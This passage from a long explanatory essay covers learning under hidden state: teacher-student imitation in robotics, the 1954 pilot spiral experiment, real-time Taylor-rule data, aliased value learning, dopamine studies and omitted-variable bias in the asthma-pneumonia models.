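Many robots now learn by a method with the same weakness. In a simulator, a program can read the whole state, including the position of every object. Engineers first give a *teacher* program this access and train it by *reinforcement learning*, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. They then train a *student* program to choose the same actions from camera images or other sensors. This is usually much faster than training the student from rewards without a teacher.

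Suppose an apprentice in the workshop has no gauge and learns from the records of an expert who has one. The expert runs the machine when it is sound and repairs it as soon as it is worn, which happens in one week out of ten. If the apprentice repairs at random one week in ten, or always copies her most common action, running the machine, and so never repairs it, the result is worth about 72, compared with 91 for the expert's own policy.

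A logbook does not help the apprentice if he learns only from the expert's records. She never leaves a worn machine running, so in her records the chance of a repair is one in ten however long ago the last one was. He would conclude that he can ignore the time since the last repair. But once he is in charge, worn machines stay in use, and that time matters a great deal.

*DAgger* (dataset aggregation) addresses this by letting the student act and recording what the teacher would have done in the situations that result. If the expert reads the gauge on the apprentice's machine, then by the seventh week after a repair she will advise another more often than not. An apprentice who logs her advice and follows what she recommends most often for each week will repair every seventh week, which is almost exactly as good as the best plan. The method would serve him less well if he could pay for an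 inspection, because the expert can see the gauge and would never advise one.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) illustrate this last problem in *RAIL* with a grid. The teacher sees all the squares around it and can go straight to the goal without turning to look. The student sees only the three squares in front of it and must turn to find out what is beside it. The teacher therefore never demonstrates turning to look, which is the behaviour the student needs most.

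The teacher may act differently in two states that look the same to the student. The student has to respond to both in the same way, so training cannot remove all of the error. Mammadov and colleagues call this an *irreducible imitation gap*. The student can copy the teacher perfectly if, given what the student observes, the rest of the teacher's observation does not affect the teacher's action.

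Even a student that could in principle copy perfectly may do badly over a long task. Mammadov and colleagues cite this bound on the loss:

V(teacher) − V(student) ≤ 2√2 × R × √ε / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward in one step, ε measures the average mismatch between the two programs' action probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a mismatch of one in a million, the bound still allows a loss of about 28R out of a maximum possible total of 100R. The loss can be this large because a small mistake can take the student into situations that the teacher never faced, where the student makes more mistakes.

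*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a related result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, T. If the student's history contains all the information that the expert used, the loss is at most proportional to T² times the student's error, so a task twice as long allows four times the loss for the same error. These are worst-case limits, and a particular student may do much better. The result also shows why memory matters, since a student that cannot see a variable now may still work it out from what it saw earlier.

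Whether the student can do so depends partly on how predictable the world is. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared copying the teacher with reinforcement learning from observations alone, using a theoretical model and simulated walking robots. They found that the choice between them depends on how randomly the hidden state changes. If the state changes predictably, a few recent observations usually identify it, and the student can do what the teacher would do. Random changes may leave the student unsure of the state, and it then needs a policy designed for uncertainty, which the teacher never learnt.

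Song and colleagues also found that the best teacher isn't always the one trained for exactly the student's task. Training the teacher with extra motor noise could produce a better student. One plausible reason is that a teacher with unreliable motors learns to leave room for error, which a student with poor sight also needs.

Mammadov and colleagues change the teacher more directly. Their method, RAIL, converts the two programs' observations into a common description. Training makes the programs' descriptions similar for the same moment and different for different moments, so the description keeps only what both programs can detect. The teacher then learns the task from this description alone. The rewards must not influence how the description forms, because otherwise the teacher's private information would get back into it.

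In several simulated environments, RAIL students did better than students trained by strong existing methods, without any further reinforcement learning. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) reports similar success with a shared description in two environments. Both studies chose environments that would expose the gap between teacher and student, so their results are weak evidence of how much the method helps on ordinary tasks. The method also has a drawback, since a teacher with less information learns more slowly and performs worse.

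Other designs keep the teacher unchanged and give the student more information. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) concerns a robot that pushes objects aside to reach a target object, so parts of the scene are often out of sight. The student receives a memory of past observations and a plan made with full knowledge of the scene before the robot starts to move.

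### Pilots who lose sight of the ground

People can also learn a task with everything in view and then have to do it from instruments. Most private pilots learn to keep an aircraft level by looking at the horizon. In the early 1950s, the foundation of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) asked the University of Illinois to devise a short course teaching such pilots to turn round and get out if they flew into cloud by mistake. Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954), in *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, describe the course and how they tested it.

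The experimenters recruited 20 pilots, aged 19 to 60, who had no experience of flying on instruments. Each pilot flew with an instructor in a Beechcraft Bonanza and wore blue goggles. Amber plastic covered the windows, and the two colours together blocked the view outside but left the panel visible. The experimenters also covered three gauges: the artificial horizon, the directional gyro and the rate-of-climb indicator. The pilots still had an airspeed indicator, an altimeter, a compass, the engine gauges and a needle that showed whether the aircraft was turning.

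All 20 got into difficulty. One pulled the nose up until the aircraft was about to stall, and the other 19 entered what pilots call a graveyard spiral, which develops in five steps:

1. The aircraft begins to turn, perhaps because of a gust or a slight imbalance.
2. The pilot does not notice the turn, or notices but fails to correct it, usually because of vertigo.
3. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the airspeed rises.
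4. The pilot sees the rising airspeed and pulls back on the controls to raise the nose.
5. In a steep bank, pulling back tightens the turn. The nose drops further, the airspeed rises again, and the pilot pulls harder.

Pulling back is the right response to a dive if the wings are level, but in a spiral the pilot has to level them first. The airspeed indicator gives the same reading in both cases, which is an example of state aliasing. The pilots could have used the turn needle, which was uncovered, to tell the two apart, but they had not learnt to combine it with the airspeed.

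A pilot who breaks out of the cloud is still in danger. According to the bulletin, the load on the wings in an abrupt pull-up, in multiples of gravity, is the square of the ratio of the aircraft's speed to its stalling speed. For a Bonanza that stalls at 65 miles per hour and is flying at 200, the load is about nine times the force of gravity, and the airframe could break at 6.6 times.

Bryan and colleagues describe a second kind of accident, the "roller coaster", in which a pilot tries to hold airspeed and altitude steady by watching only those two gauges. The readings lag behind the aircraft, so the pilot may think it is at the top of a climb when the nose is already pointing down. Each correction comes too late and makes the next swing larger. Doyle's phase margin measures how much of this lag a controller can tolerate.

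The course did not try to turn the pilots into instrument fliers. It taught them a procedure that needed very little interpretation:

- Take both hands off the control wheel.
- Lower the landing gear and reduce the power.
- Set the trim and the engine to marks found beforehand, so that the aircraft settles at a slow, steady speed.
- Keep the turn needle centred with the rudder throughout.
- Turn back by rudder and compass, then descend.

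The aircraft's own stability controlled most of its motion, so the pilots had only one needle to watch closely. Each pilot flew three tests after four lessons (five for two of the pilots), and 59 of the 60 tests were successful. In the one failure, the pilot forgot to reset the engine and lost height steadily until the instructor warned him at about 100 feet. Afterwards, two pilots tried keeping their hands on the wheel to smooth out the swings in pitch, but their mistimed corrections made the swings worse. The tests came at the end of the course and in the same aircraft, so they show that the pilots had learnt the procedure but not how long they would remember it.

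The first flights became much better known than the training. AOPA's *The lost lessons of ‘178 seconds to live’* describes how a 1993 magazine article turned the average time to loss of control into a countdown to death. Safety agencies reprinted the article, and AOPA's safety institute later made a video of it with a heartbeat on the soundtrack.

The bulletin gives an average of 178 seconds, but the times ranged from 20 seconds to 8 minutes. Seven pilots lasted 65 seconds or less, and four lasted at least six minutes. Timing stopped when the aircraft reached a dangerous speed or attitude, which would happen before a crash.

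The conditions were also harder than many pilots would face. The three covered gauges included the artificial horizon, which shows bank and pitch directly. None of the pilots had flown a Bonanza solo. Bryan and colleagues chose that aircraft because their procedure was hardest to carry out in it, and they loaded it with its weight as far back as the rules allowed. Nobody flew with a full panel or in a familiar aircraft for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer pilots would last in their own aircraft with all the gauges working. It still supports the broader claim that pilots without instrument training are in serious danger in cloud.

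In *General Aviation Pilot Performance Following Unannounced In-Flight Loss of Vacuum System*, Roy and Beringer (2002) tested 41 instrument-rated pilots, who did have that training. The researchers regard the 1954 panel as sufficient for flying on instruments. During the flights, they secretly disabled the attitude indicator and, in most cases, the heading display. All 25 pilots in a Piper Archer, a simpler aircraft, kept control. Four of the 16 pilots in a Bonanza lost control, all with both displays disabled. Training therefore does not remove the danger in a demanding aircraft. The Archer pilots also took almost seven minutes on average to report a problem.

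### Judging a decision by data that came later

A pilot's gauges may lag by seconds, while a central bank's first figures for the economy arrive weeks late, and statisticians keep revising them for years. Anyone who later judges the bank by the revised figures is comparing its decisions with what someone with much better information would have done.

In 1993, the economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the United States Federal Reserve controls:

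interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

All the quantities are percentages, and the output gap is how far the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain. With inflation at 3% and output 1% below that level, the formula gives an interest rate of 5%. Taylor's formula matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well, and many people began to use it to judge whether policy was too loose or too tight.

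But Taylor had used revised data. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (1997) used the forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff had prepared each quarter to calculate what the formula would have recommended at the time. The staff's estimates of the output gap averaged −1.25%, compared with −0.23% in the data available in 1994. The staff's lower estimates alone reduce the recommended rate by half a percentage point. The difference between the two sets of recommendations had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points across quarters and reached almost 2 points.

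The formula also matched the Federal Reserve's decisions less closely when it used the figures available at the time. The standard deviation of the difference between the actual and recommended rates rose from 0.52 points to 0.68. Predicting no change from the previous quarter's rate would have been more accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

The revisions can even reverse how people explain a decision. In the revised data, the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate below the rate given by the formula in 1992, and some observers explained the gap as a response to financial "headwinds" that were holding the economy back. That explanation had the direction of the gap wrong for the data available at the time, which put the Fed's rate above the formula's throughout 1992 because the recovery looked much weaker then than it did after several revisions.

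Outsiders can also misread what a decision maker was trying to do. Orphanides estimated the Federal Reserve's response to current inflation using the data available at the time. In some versions of the estimate, the response was close to zero, which would suggest reckless policy. When he instead used the staff's forecasts of inflation three or four quarters ahead, the response was close to Taylor's 1.5. The officials seem to have been reacting to the inflation they expected. The evidence covers only 24 quarters, and the staff's forecasts may not have matched the officials' own views. In the version published in 2001, Orphanides again warns that estimates based on revised data can mislead.

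Earlier that year, in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (2001), Orphanides had applied the approach to data from 1966 to 1995. Economists working with revised data had blamed the high inflation of the 1970s on the Federal Reserve's weak response to expected inflation. Using the information available at the time, he found that the Fed responded strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. If that is right, officials in the 1970s were responding strongly to inaccurate information about the economy, and promising to respond more strongly would not have been enough to prevent the inflation.

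Simple rules can still be useful. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, measured how closely policy in nine countries followed several such rules, using only the data that officials had at the time. Economies were more stable when policy stayed closer to a rule, mainly because inflation was steadier. The direction of causation is uncertain, since central banks may find it easier to follow a rule when the economy is calm.

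## How do learners attach wrong values to what they see?

A decision-maker who knows the odds and the rewards can calculate the value of each state. An animal or a learning program usually has to learn values by trial and error, and it can attach them only to what it observes. If two states produce the same observation, the learner averages their results. That average depends on how often the learner has been in each state, so it can change even if nothing in the world has changed.

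### One lever, two rooms

Suppose two rooms look alike and each contains a lever. Pressing the lever pays +10 in the north room and −10 in the south room. A learner that can't tell the rooms apart keeps one estimate, Q, for both levers. After each press, it moves the estimate a little towards the payoff r:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

With a small learning rate α, such as 0.1, Q settles around 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 if 80% of the learner's visits are to the north room, and around −6 if only 20% are. Both values are wrong, because the payoff is +10 in the north room and −10 in the other.

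Wrong values are another result of state aliasing, which does harm when states that look the same require different actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that sees only forwards and should back up if there is a battery charger behind it.

A learner that could tell the rooms apart would press levers only in the north room. If 80% of visits were to that room, it would earn 8 per visit on average instead of 6. If only 20% were, it would earn 2 per visit on average, while the learner with an estimate of −6 presses no levers and earns nothing.

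The damage can be worse if the mix of rooms changes. A learner that starts with an estimate of +6 and is then mostly in the south room presses the lever about seven times, on average, before its estimate falls below zero and it stops. If the old mix returns, the learner will never find out unless it sometimes presses the lever despite expecting a loss.

### How the error spreads to earlier steps

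Most rewards come several steps after the choice that led to them. *Temporal-difference learning* deals with this by using the learner's own estimate for the next step in place of the rewards still to come. After observation X, the learner receives a reward r and sees the next observation, X′. It then updates the value of X:

V(X) ← V(X) + α [r + γ V(X′) − V(X)]

The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*, and γ is again the discount factor.

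Now suppose that a red corridor always leads to the north room and a blue corridor always leads to the south room. The learner takes the red corridor 80% of the time and presses every lever it finds, so it values both rooms at +6. Walking down a corridor gives no reward, so with γ = 0.9 the learner values each corridor at 0.9 × 6, or +5.4. The red corridor is really worth +9 and the blue one −9. The learner can tell the corridors apart, but it has no reason to prefer either.

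More practice does not correct this. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved that one-step temporal-difference learning converges to values of this kind under a fixed policy. They give an example with a similar structure, which they credit to Richard Sutton. They also proved that *Q-learning*, which learns a value for each action in the same one-step way, converges to similarly distorted values if the learner follows a fixed policy that tries every action.

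A learner could instead wait for the lever's payoff before updating the corridors, which would give the correct +9 and −9. Many programs compromise using a setting called λ (lambda), which runs from 0 (the one-step rule) to 1 (waiting until the end). With λ = 0.5, the red corridor gets 7.2 and the blue one −1.8, so the learner at least prefers the better corridor.

A learner's values may never settle if its policy changes as it learns. Suppose the learner starts half its days in the north room. On the other days it starts at a fork, where it can take a sure 3 or enter the south room, which it can't tell apart from the north room. If it always takes the 3, it only presses the lever that gives +10, so its estimate rises and entering the room looks better than 3. If it always enters the room, half its presses lose 10, so its estimate falls towards zero and the 3 looks better. A learner that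 takes whichever option looks better will keep switching between them, and will enter the losing room on about half its days at the fork.

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, found this kind of instability in programs that choose where to look. Such a program sees only what it attends to, so different situations often look the same to it. They called this problem *perceptual aliasing* and showed that it causes the instability. In their task, a program had to move blocks with a robotic arm while attending to two blocks at a time, and one-step Q-learning did only slightly better than choosing at random. Their own system looked around before each action and used a modified learning rule to suppress the effects of aliasing, but it worked only for a restricted class of problems.

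### When a coin toss beats every fixed rule

Rolling a die helped the workshop without a log only slightly, but acting at random can help much more. Suppose a ferry pilot works in thick fog and has no memory of the last trip. Steering west from the east bank or east from the west bank completes a crossing and earns 10. Steering the wrong way runs the boat into the bank it started from and loses 10.

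A pilot who always steers west earns 10 at most once, then hits the west bank on every later trip and loses 10 each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is at best 10 − 90, or −80. A pilot who tosses a coin before each trip averages 0, and one who can see the bank earns 100.

Singh and colleagues used a problem with this structure to prove that a randomised memoryless policy can beat every deterministic one by any margin, because the gap grows with the size of the rewards. When the learner sees the whole state, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Standard Q-learning searches only for deterministic policies, so it would never settle on the coin toss. A pilot who remembered the last direction and alternated would do better still, earning at least 80.

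The best memoryless policy can depend on where the learner starts, so Singh and colleagues recommended judging policies by their average reward per step, which does not depend on the starting point in the class of problems they studied.

According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable problems. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, but methods that look more than one step ahead often find very good ones.

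### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle about memoryless choice in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver's route home has two exits that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

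If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Here too, a randomised policy beats both deterministic ones.

The dispute is about what he should do when he reaches a junction. Under this plan, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two nights out of three. Three in every five junctions he meets are therefore first junctions, so he might put the probability that he is at the first at 0.6. Suppose he now chooses a new p for this junction and any later one. His expected payoff seems to be

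0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4(1 − p) + p)

His expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to his plan. He has learnt nothing he did not expect when he made the plan, yet he now seems to have a reason to abandon it. If he followed that reasoning every night, he would average only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver can choose only what to do at the junction where he is, and has to take his behaviour at the other as given. He is at the second junction with probability 0.4, so exiting is worth 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 if he is at the second junction. If he is at the first, it is worth 2, because he will exit at the next junction with probability 1/3 and go on to the motel otherwise. Continuing is therefore also worth 1.6 on average (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1). Since neither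 action is better, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Nobody disputes that a plan of 2/3 gives the highest average over many nights. The disagreement is over whether a new decision at one junction also changes what the driver does at the other. Someone might object to Aumann and his colleagues that a driver who reasons the same way at both junctions can't treat his other choice as fixed. But the calculation in favour of 1/3 has a worse problem, because it changes the plan while keeping the old plan's probability of being at the first junction. Under a plan of 1/3, that probability would be 0.75.

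A learning program would face the same question if it drove the route many times and gradually shifted its probability towards whichever action seemed better. If it scores each action by the payoff at the end of the night, it will settle at a probability of continuing of p = 2/3, where both actions average 1.6. If it uses the one-step rule, it assigns the second junction the same value as any junction. At p = 2/3, that value is 4/3, although the second junction is worth 2. Continuing then scores 1.2 and exiting scores 1.6, so the program exits more often. It settles at p = 1/3 and earns an average of 1 a night instead of 4/3.

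### Learning that moves away from a good policy

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculated the size of this effect in a control problem with an exact solution. The problem is abstract, but one can picture a boat that has to stay beside a buoy in a changing current. Let v be its distance from the buoy, z the current and u the push of the engine:

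v′ = z + u

z′ = −z − 0.3v + random disturbance

The prime again means the rate of change. The penalty at each moment, v² + u², counts both distance and effort. The learner reads v every 0.05 units of time but never sees z. Its policy is u = −kv, where k is the gain, so it pushes harder the further it is from the buoy.

The best policy of this kind has k = 1.649 and an average penalty of 0.2196. The ideal controller's penalty is 0.1989, so the lack of memory adds only 10.4%. (Gözel's abstract describes this ideal controller as one that observes everything, but the calculation uses a Kalman filter, which estimates the current from past readings. The difference should be small here, because the boat's movement reveals the recent current.)

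The learner is an *actor-critic* program. The critic uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the future penalty from the current reading. The actor makes small random changes to the engine's push and raises or lowers k based on the critic's estimates. Gözel found that the expected change in k is zero only at k = 24.79, where the average penalty is 0.2964, 35% higher than under the best memoryless policy.

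The cause is the critic's estimate of the penalty for being far from the buoy. The critic fits a quadratic in v. Gözel chose this form because the true values are quadratic, so the error can't come from the formula being too simple. The coefficient of v², the *curvature*, determines how steeply the estimated penalty rises with distance. At the best memoryless policy, the critic's estimate of the curvature is 16.7, while Gözel gives the true figure as 1.11.

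The one-step rule leads to this formula for the estimate:

curvature = h (1 + k²) / (1 − βc²)

Here h is the time between readings, β is the discount per reading (0.9975), and c is the correlation between one reading and the next. The top line is the penalty during one interval for being one unit from the buoy. The bottom line comes from adding up the later penalties, as if each were βc² times the one before.

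On average, the current pushes the boat out as fast as the engine brings it back, so successive readings are almost the same, with c at about 0.996. The critic has no term for the current, so it treats distance as lasting and in effect adds up the penalty over about 90 readings. If the engine alone determined how the distance changed, each reading would be about 0.92 times the previous one, the penalty would add up over about 6 readings, and the formula would give a curvature of about 1.2.

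The error comes from chaining many short steps. A correlation of 0.996 from one reading to the next would imply a correlation of about 0.92 after 20 readings. In Gözel's model, the true correlation after 20 readings is about 0.57, because the current has changed by then.

However, the figure of 1.11 may exaggerate the critic's error, because it includes only the penalty caused by the distance itself. A large distance is also a sign that the current is pushing outwards. Including that effect would raise the true figure to about 3, based on the model's equations, and the critic's estimate would then be about five times too high instead of fifteen.

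Because distance appears to carry such a large penalty, the actor keeps raising k. At k = 24.79, each push is strong enough to carry the boat past the buoy, and the engine cancels the current almost exactly. The boat hardly moves, and nearly all the penalty comes from the engine. Taking readings more often makes the gain worse, since halving the interval between them roughly doubles the k at which learning would stop.

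Gözel also ran the learning program six times, starting each run at the best memoryless policy. All six runs moved away from it and reached a k of about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. When the critic received the current as an input, the expected change in k at the best policy was zero, even though the actor still did not receive it.

The critic can also avoid most of the bias by counting more of the actual penalties before it relies on its own estimate. λ again controls this. The table gives the average look-ahead in multiples of the time over which the current fades.

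| λ | Average look-ahead | Penalty above the best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 14 | 0.1% |

Most of the improvement comes between 0.98 and 0.99. The right setting depends on the problem, because the look-ahead must last longer than the hidden variable's influence. In the cases Gözel examined, the excess penalty had halved once the look-ahead reached about 2 to 3.5 times the period over which the current fades.

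Gözel then tested these predictions with neural networks trained by proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The median penalty was about 45% above that of the best memoryless policy with λ = 0.9, and about 6% above with λ = 0.99. Giving the networks the last 32 readings, which contain enough information to estimate the current, lowered these figures only to 44% and 3%. Gözel had also predicted that a fixed amount of random exploration would protect a good policy at λ = 0.9, but it did so in none of the five runs.

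Gözel states several limits of the work. The exact results cover one solvable case, with a single observed quantity and a linear policy. They describe the expected update and do not prove that an actual run converges to k = 24.79. The formula for the gain at which learning stops also assumes bell-curve disturbances. With four other kinds of disturbance, that gain ranged from about 9 to about 30, although the penalty there hardly changed. In some of the neural-network runs, k rose and then collapsed towards zero, which the theory does not explain.

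The result on memory is the least certain, because an earlier version of Gözel's program did benefit from past readings over shorter training, and nobody has yet tested networks with built-in memory on this problem. The analysis does establish that a poor result under partial observability need not mean the learner lacked a good policy.

### Dopamine and hidden states

Temporal-difference learning interests neuroscientists because some dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain seem to signal its prediction error. These cells respond strongly to an unexpected reward and weakly to an expected one. If the brain learns this way, it must also have some means of dealing with states that look alike.

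Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, compared two tasks in which mice smelled an odour and then waited a varying time for a reward. The reward came in every trial of one task and in 90% of trials of the other.

When the reward was certain, the dopamine response was smaller the later the reward came. This makes sense because a mouse that has waited a long time can expect the reward at any moment. When the experimenters sometimes withheld the reward, the response was larger the later it came. A long wait might then mean that no reward was coming, so a late reward was a surprise. If the chance of a reward is 90% at the start and half the possible delays have passed, the probability that it is still coming is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.82. Once 95% have passed, the probability is about 0.31.

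While the mouse waited, it heard and smelled nothing, whether or not a reward was coming. Its dopamine response still changed as a belief state would. Starkweather and colleagues concluded that the brain combines stored values with inference about the hidden state.

A year later, Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, repeated the result and looked for the source of the inference. They used a drug to silence much of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The pattern remained when the reward was certain but disappeared when it was uncertain. Both tasks depend on timing, so the drug seems to have disrupted the inference rather than the mice's sense of time. The experiment used only four mice per task. The drug did not change how the mice licked in anticipation of the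 reward, so the result supports a claim about the dopamine signal more than one about behaviour.

Later experiments tested the idea in other ways. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, 11 mice smelled the same odour before a small reward in some blocks of trials and a large one in others. The experimenters then occasionally gave rewards of intermediate size. The dopamine response rose and fell as the size of the reward increased, as expected if the mice first inferred which kind of block they were in and then compared the reward with the usual one for that block. If they had learnt one average value for the odour, the response should have risen steadily.

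*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* describes a test in which mice chose between two options. A simple learner changes its value for an option only after choosing it. A mouse that infers which option is currently good can update its values for both after choosing either one. The dopamine signal in these mice reflected past results from both options, which supports the idea that they used inference.

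It is less clear that dopamine drives the resulting choices. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* points out that people behave differently at weekends because they know the situation has changed, without having to relearn each Saturday the value of going to work. In a two-step task for mice, rewards strongly affected later choices, but switching dopamine cells on or off when the result arrived did not. A reward can apparently change behaviour by giving information about the state, without first changing a stored value.

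### The orbitofrontal cortex

Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, keeps track of states that look alike. Animals with damage there can still learn which actions bring rewards, but they have trouble with certain tasks. Wilson and colleagues suggested that these animals lose the ability to distinguish states that differ only in something they have to remember or infer.

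The clearest case is delayed alternation. A monkey chooses between two options, and the reward is always under the one it did not choose last time. This has the same structure as the ferry in fog. Healthy monkeys got about 90% right. With a five-second delay between choices, monkeys with orbitofrontal damage did no better than chance after 2,000 trials, and chance is the best a policy without memory can do. Other damaged monkeys learnt to alternate when there was no delay. They could evidently still learn values, so the difficulty seems to be remembering the last choice during the delay.

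The same idea explains *reversal learning*, in which the rewarded side switches once the animal has learnt it. In a 1969 experiment, monkeys with orbitofrontal damage learnt the first side as quickly as healthy ones but made more errors after each switch. Wilson and colleagues simulated both groups with the same learning rule and changed only the states. The model of a healthy monkey had two states, defined by its last action and the result, and kept separate values for each. After a switch, it could return to values it had learnt earlier. The model of a damaged monkey had one state, so it had to unlearn the old values every time.

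These simulations explain results already known, and the researchers could choose the states to suit each task. The theory also made new predictions. When rewards stop, healthy animals gradually stop responding, but they often start again after a break, which suggests they kept the old values. According to the theory, animals with orbitofrontal damage should not start again, because they have overwritten those values.

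In *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, Schuck, Cai and colleagues tested the idea by scanning volunteers' brains during a task with 16 states. The researchers used activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to identify states that the volunteers could not see directly. This shows that the region carries information about those states, but not that people need it there to make their choices.

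Other researchers think the orbitofrontal cortex mainly represents value. Zhou, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Rat orbitofrontal ensemble activity contains multiplexed but dissociable representations of value*, found signals for both value and task structure in rats, and suggested that the two theories may describe ends of a continuum that depends on how complex the task is. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* attributes the effects of silencing the region in rats to the loss of a signal for the value of outcomes that the animals use to update their strategy. That account fits tasks in which preferences are changing, but it explains delayed alternation less well, because removing a short delay was enough to let monkeys with damage to the region learn the task.

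## What happens when the model leaves out a variable that matters?

A learner that can't tell two rooms apart gives both the same average value. Similarly, an analyst who leaves a variable that matters out of a statistical model compares groups that differ in ways the data do not show. A helpful action can then look harmful, and more data of the same kind will make the wrong answer look more certain.

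### A good drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a severe form of a disease and 100 with a mild form. A drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 50% to 60% in severe patients and from 85% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors give it mainly to the patients in most danger, so 80 severe patients and 20 mild ones receive it.

| | Survivors with the drug | Survivors without the drug |
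|---|---|---|
| Severe | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 19 of 20 (95%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| All | 67 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

An analyst whose records do not include severity has only the bottom row. She will conclude that the drug lowers survival by 11 points.

The error is an *omitted-variable bias*, and it follows a simple formula:

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted variable on the outcome) × (its imbalance between the groups)

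Severe illness lowers survival by 35 points. It affects 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, an imbalance of 0.6. The estimate is therefore the true effect of 10 points minus 35 × 0.6, or −11 points. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula, while statisticians call it Cochran's formula. If the analyst has adjusted for other variables, such as age, only the imbalance that remains matters, according to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024).

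The formula also shows when an omission is harmless. Leaving out eye colour does no damage if it has no effect on survival, and leaving out severity does no damage if severe cases are equally common in both groups.

The number of patients does not appear in the formula, so adding patients does not reduce the error. With 200 patients, the analyst's 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect runs from about −23 to +1 points, so she might admit she is unsure whether it does harm. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval runs from −12.2 to −9.8, and she becomes confident in an estimate that is still wrong by 21 points. Recording severity would help her, and so would assigning the drug by coin toss. The coin toss would make severe cases equally common in both groups, and survival would be 77.5% with the drug and 67.5% without it.

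If she can do neither, she can still try to work out which way an unrecorded variable would push the estimate. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes how researchers informally "sign the bias" by reasoning about the two factors in the formula. More formal methods calculate how strong the variable would have to be to change the conclusion. One method limits how much the odds of treatment may differ between two patients who look identical in the records. Here the odds are 4 to 1 for a severe patient and 1 to 4 for a mild one, so they differ by a factor of 16. *Long Story Short* (2021) derives limits on the bias for estimates made with machine learning. All these limits depend on a judgment of how strong an unmeasured variable could plausibly be.

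### Asthma as protection against pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one program that produced readable rules and found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they survived more often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

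The omitted variable here is the care patients received after admission. The project's most accurate programs were neural networks, which had presumably learnt the same pattern, but nobody could find it by inspecting them. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they rejected them because they couldn't tell which other patterns of this kind the networks contained. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive unusually intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The project instead used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a visible weight.

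Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Their newer method draws a separate graph of the risk for each fact about a patient, such as age or heart rate, and adds the results, along with the effects of a few pairs of facts. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tested. Given a patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 84% for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that early and intensive care also explained the results for lung disease and chest pain, but they had not confirmed it.

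A doctor can delete or redraw the asthma graph, but only if she already knows that asthma is dangerous. Readable models therefore help people notice errors that contradict what they know, but help less with false patterns that look plausible. Deleting one graph may also leave part of the pattern in related facts, such as wheezing.

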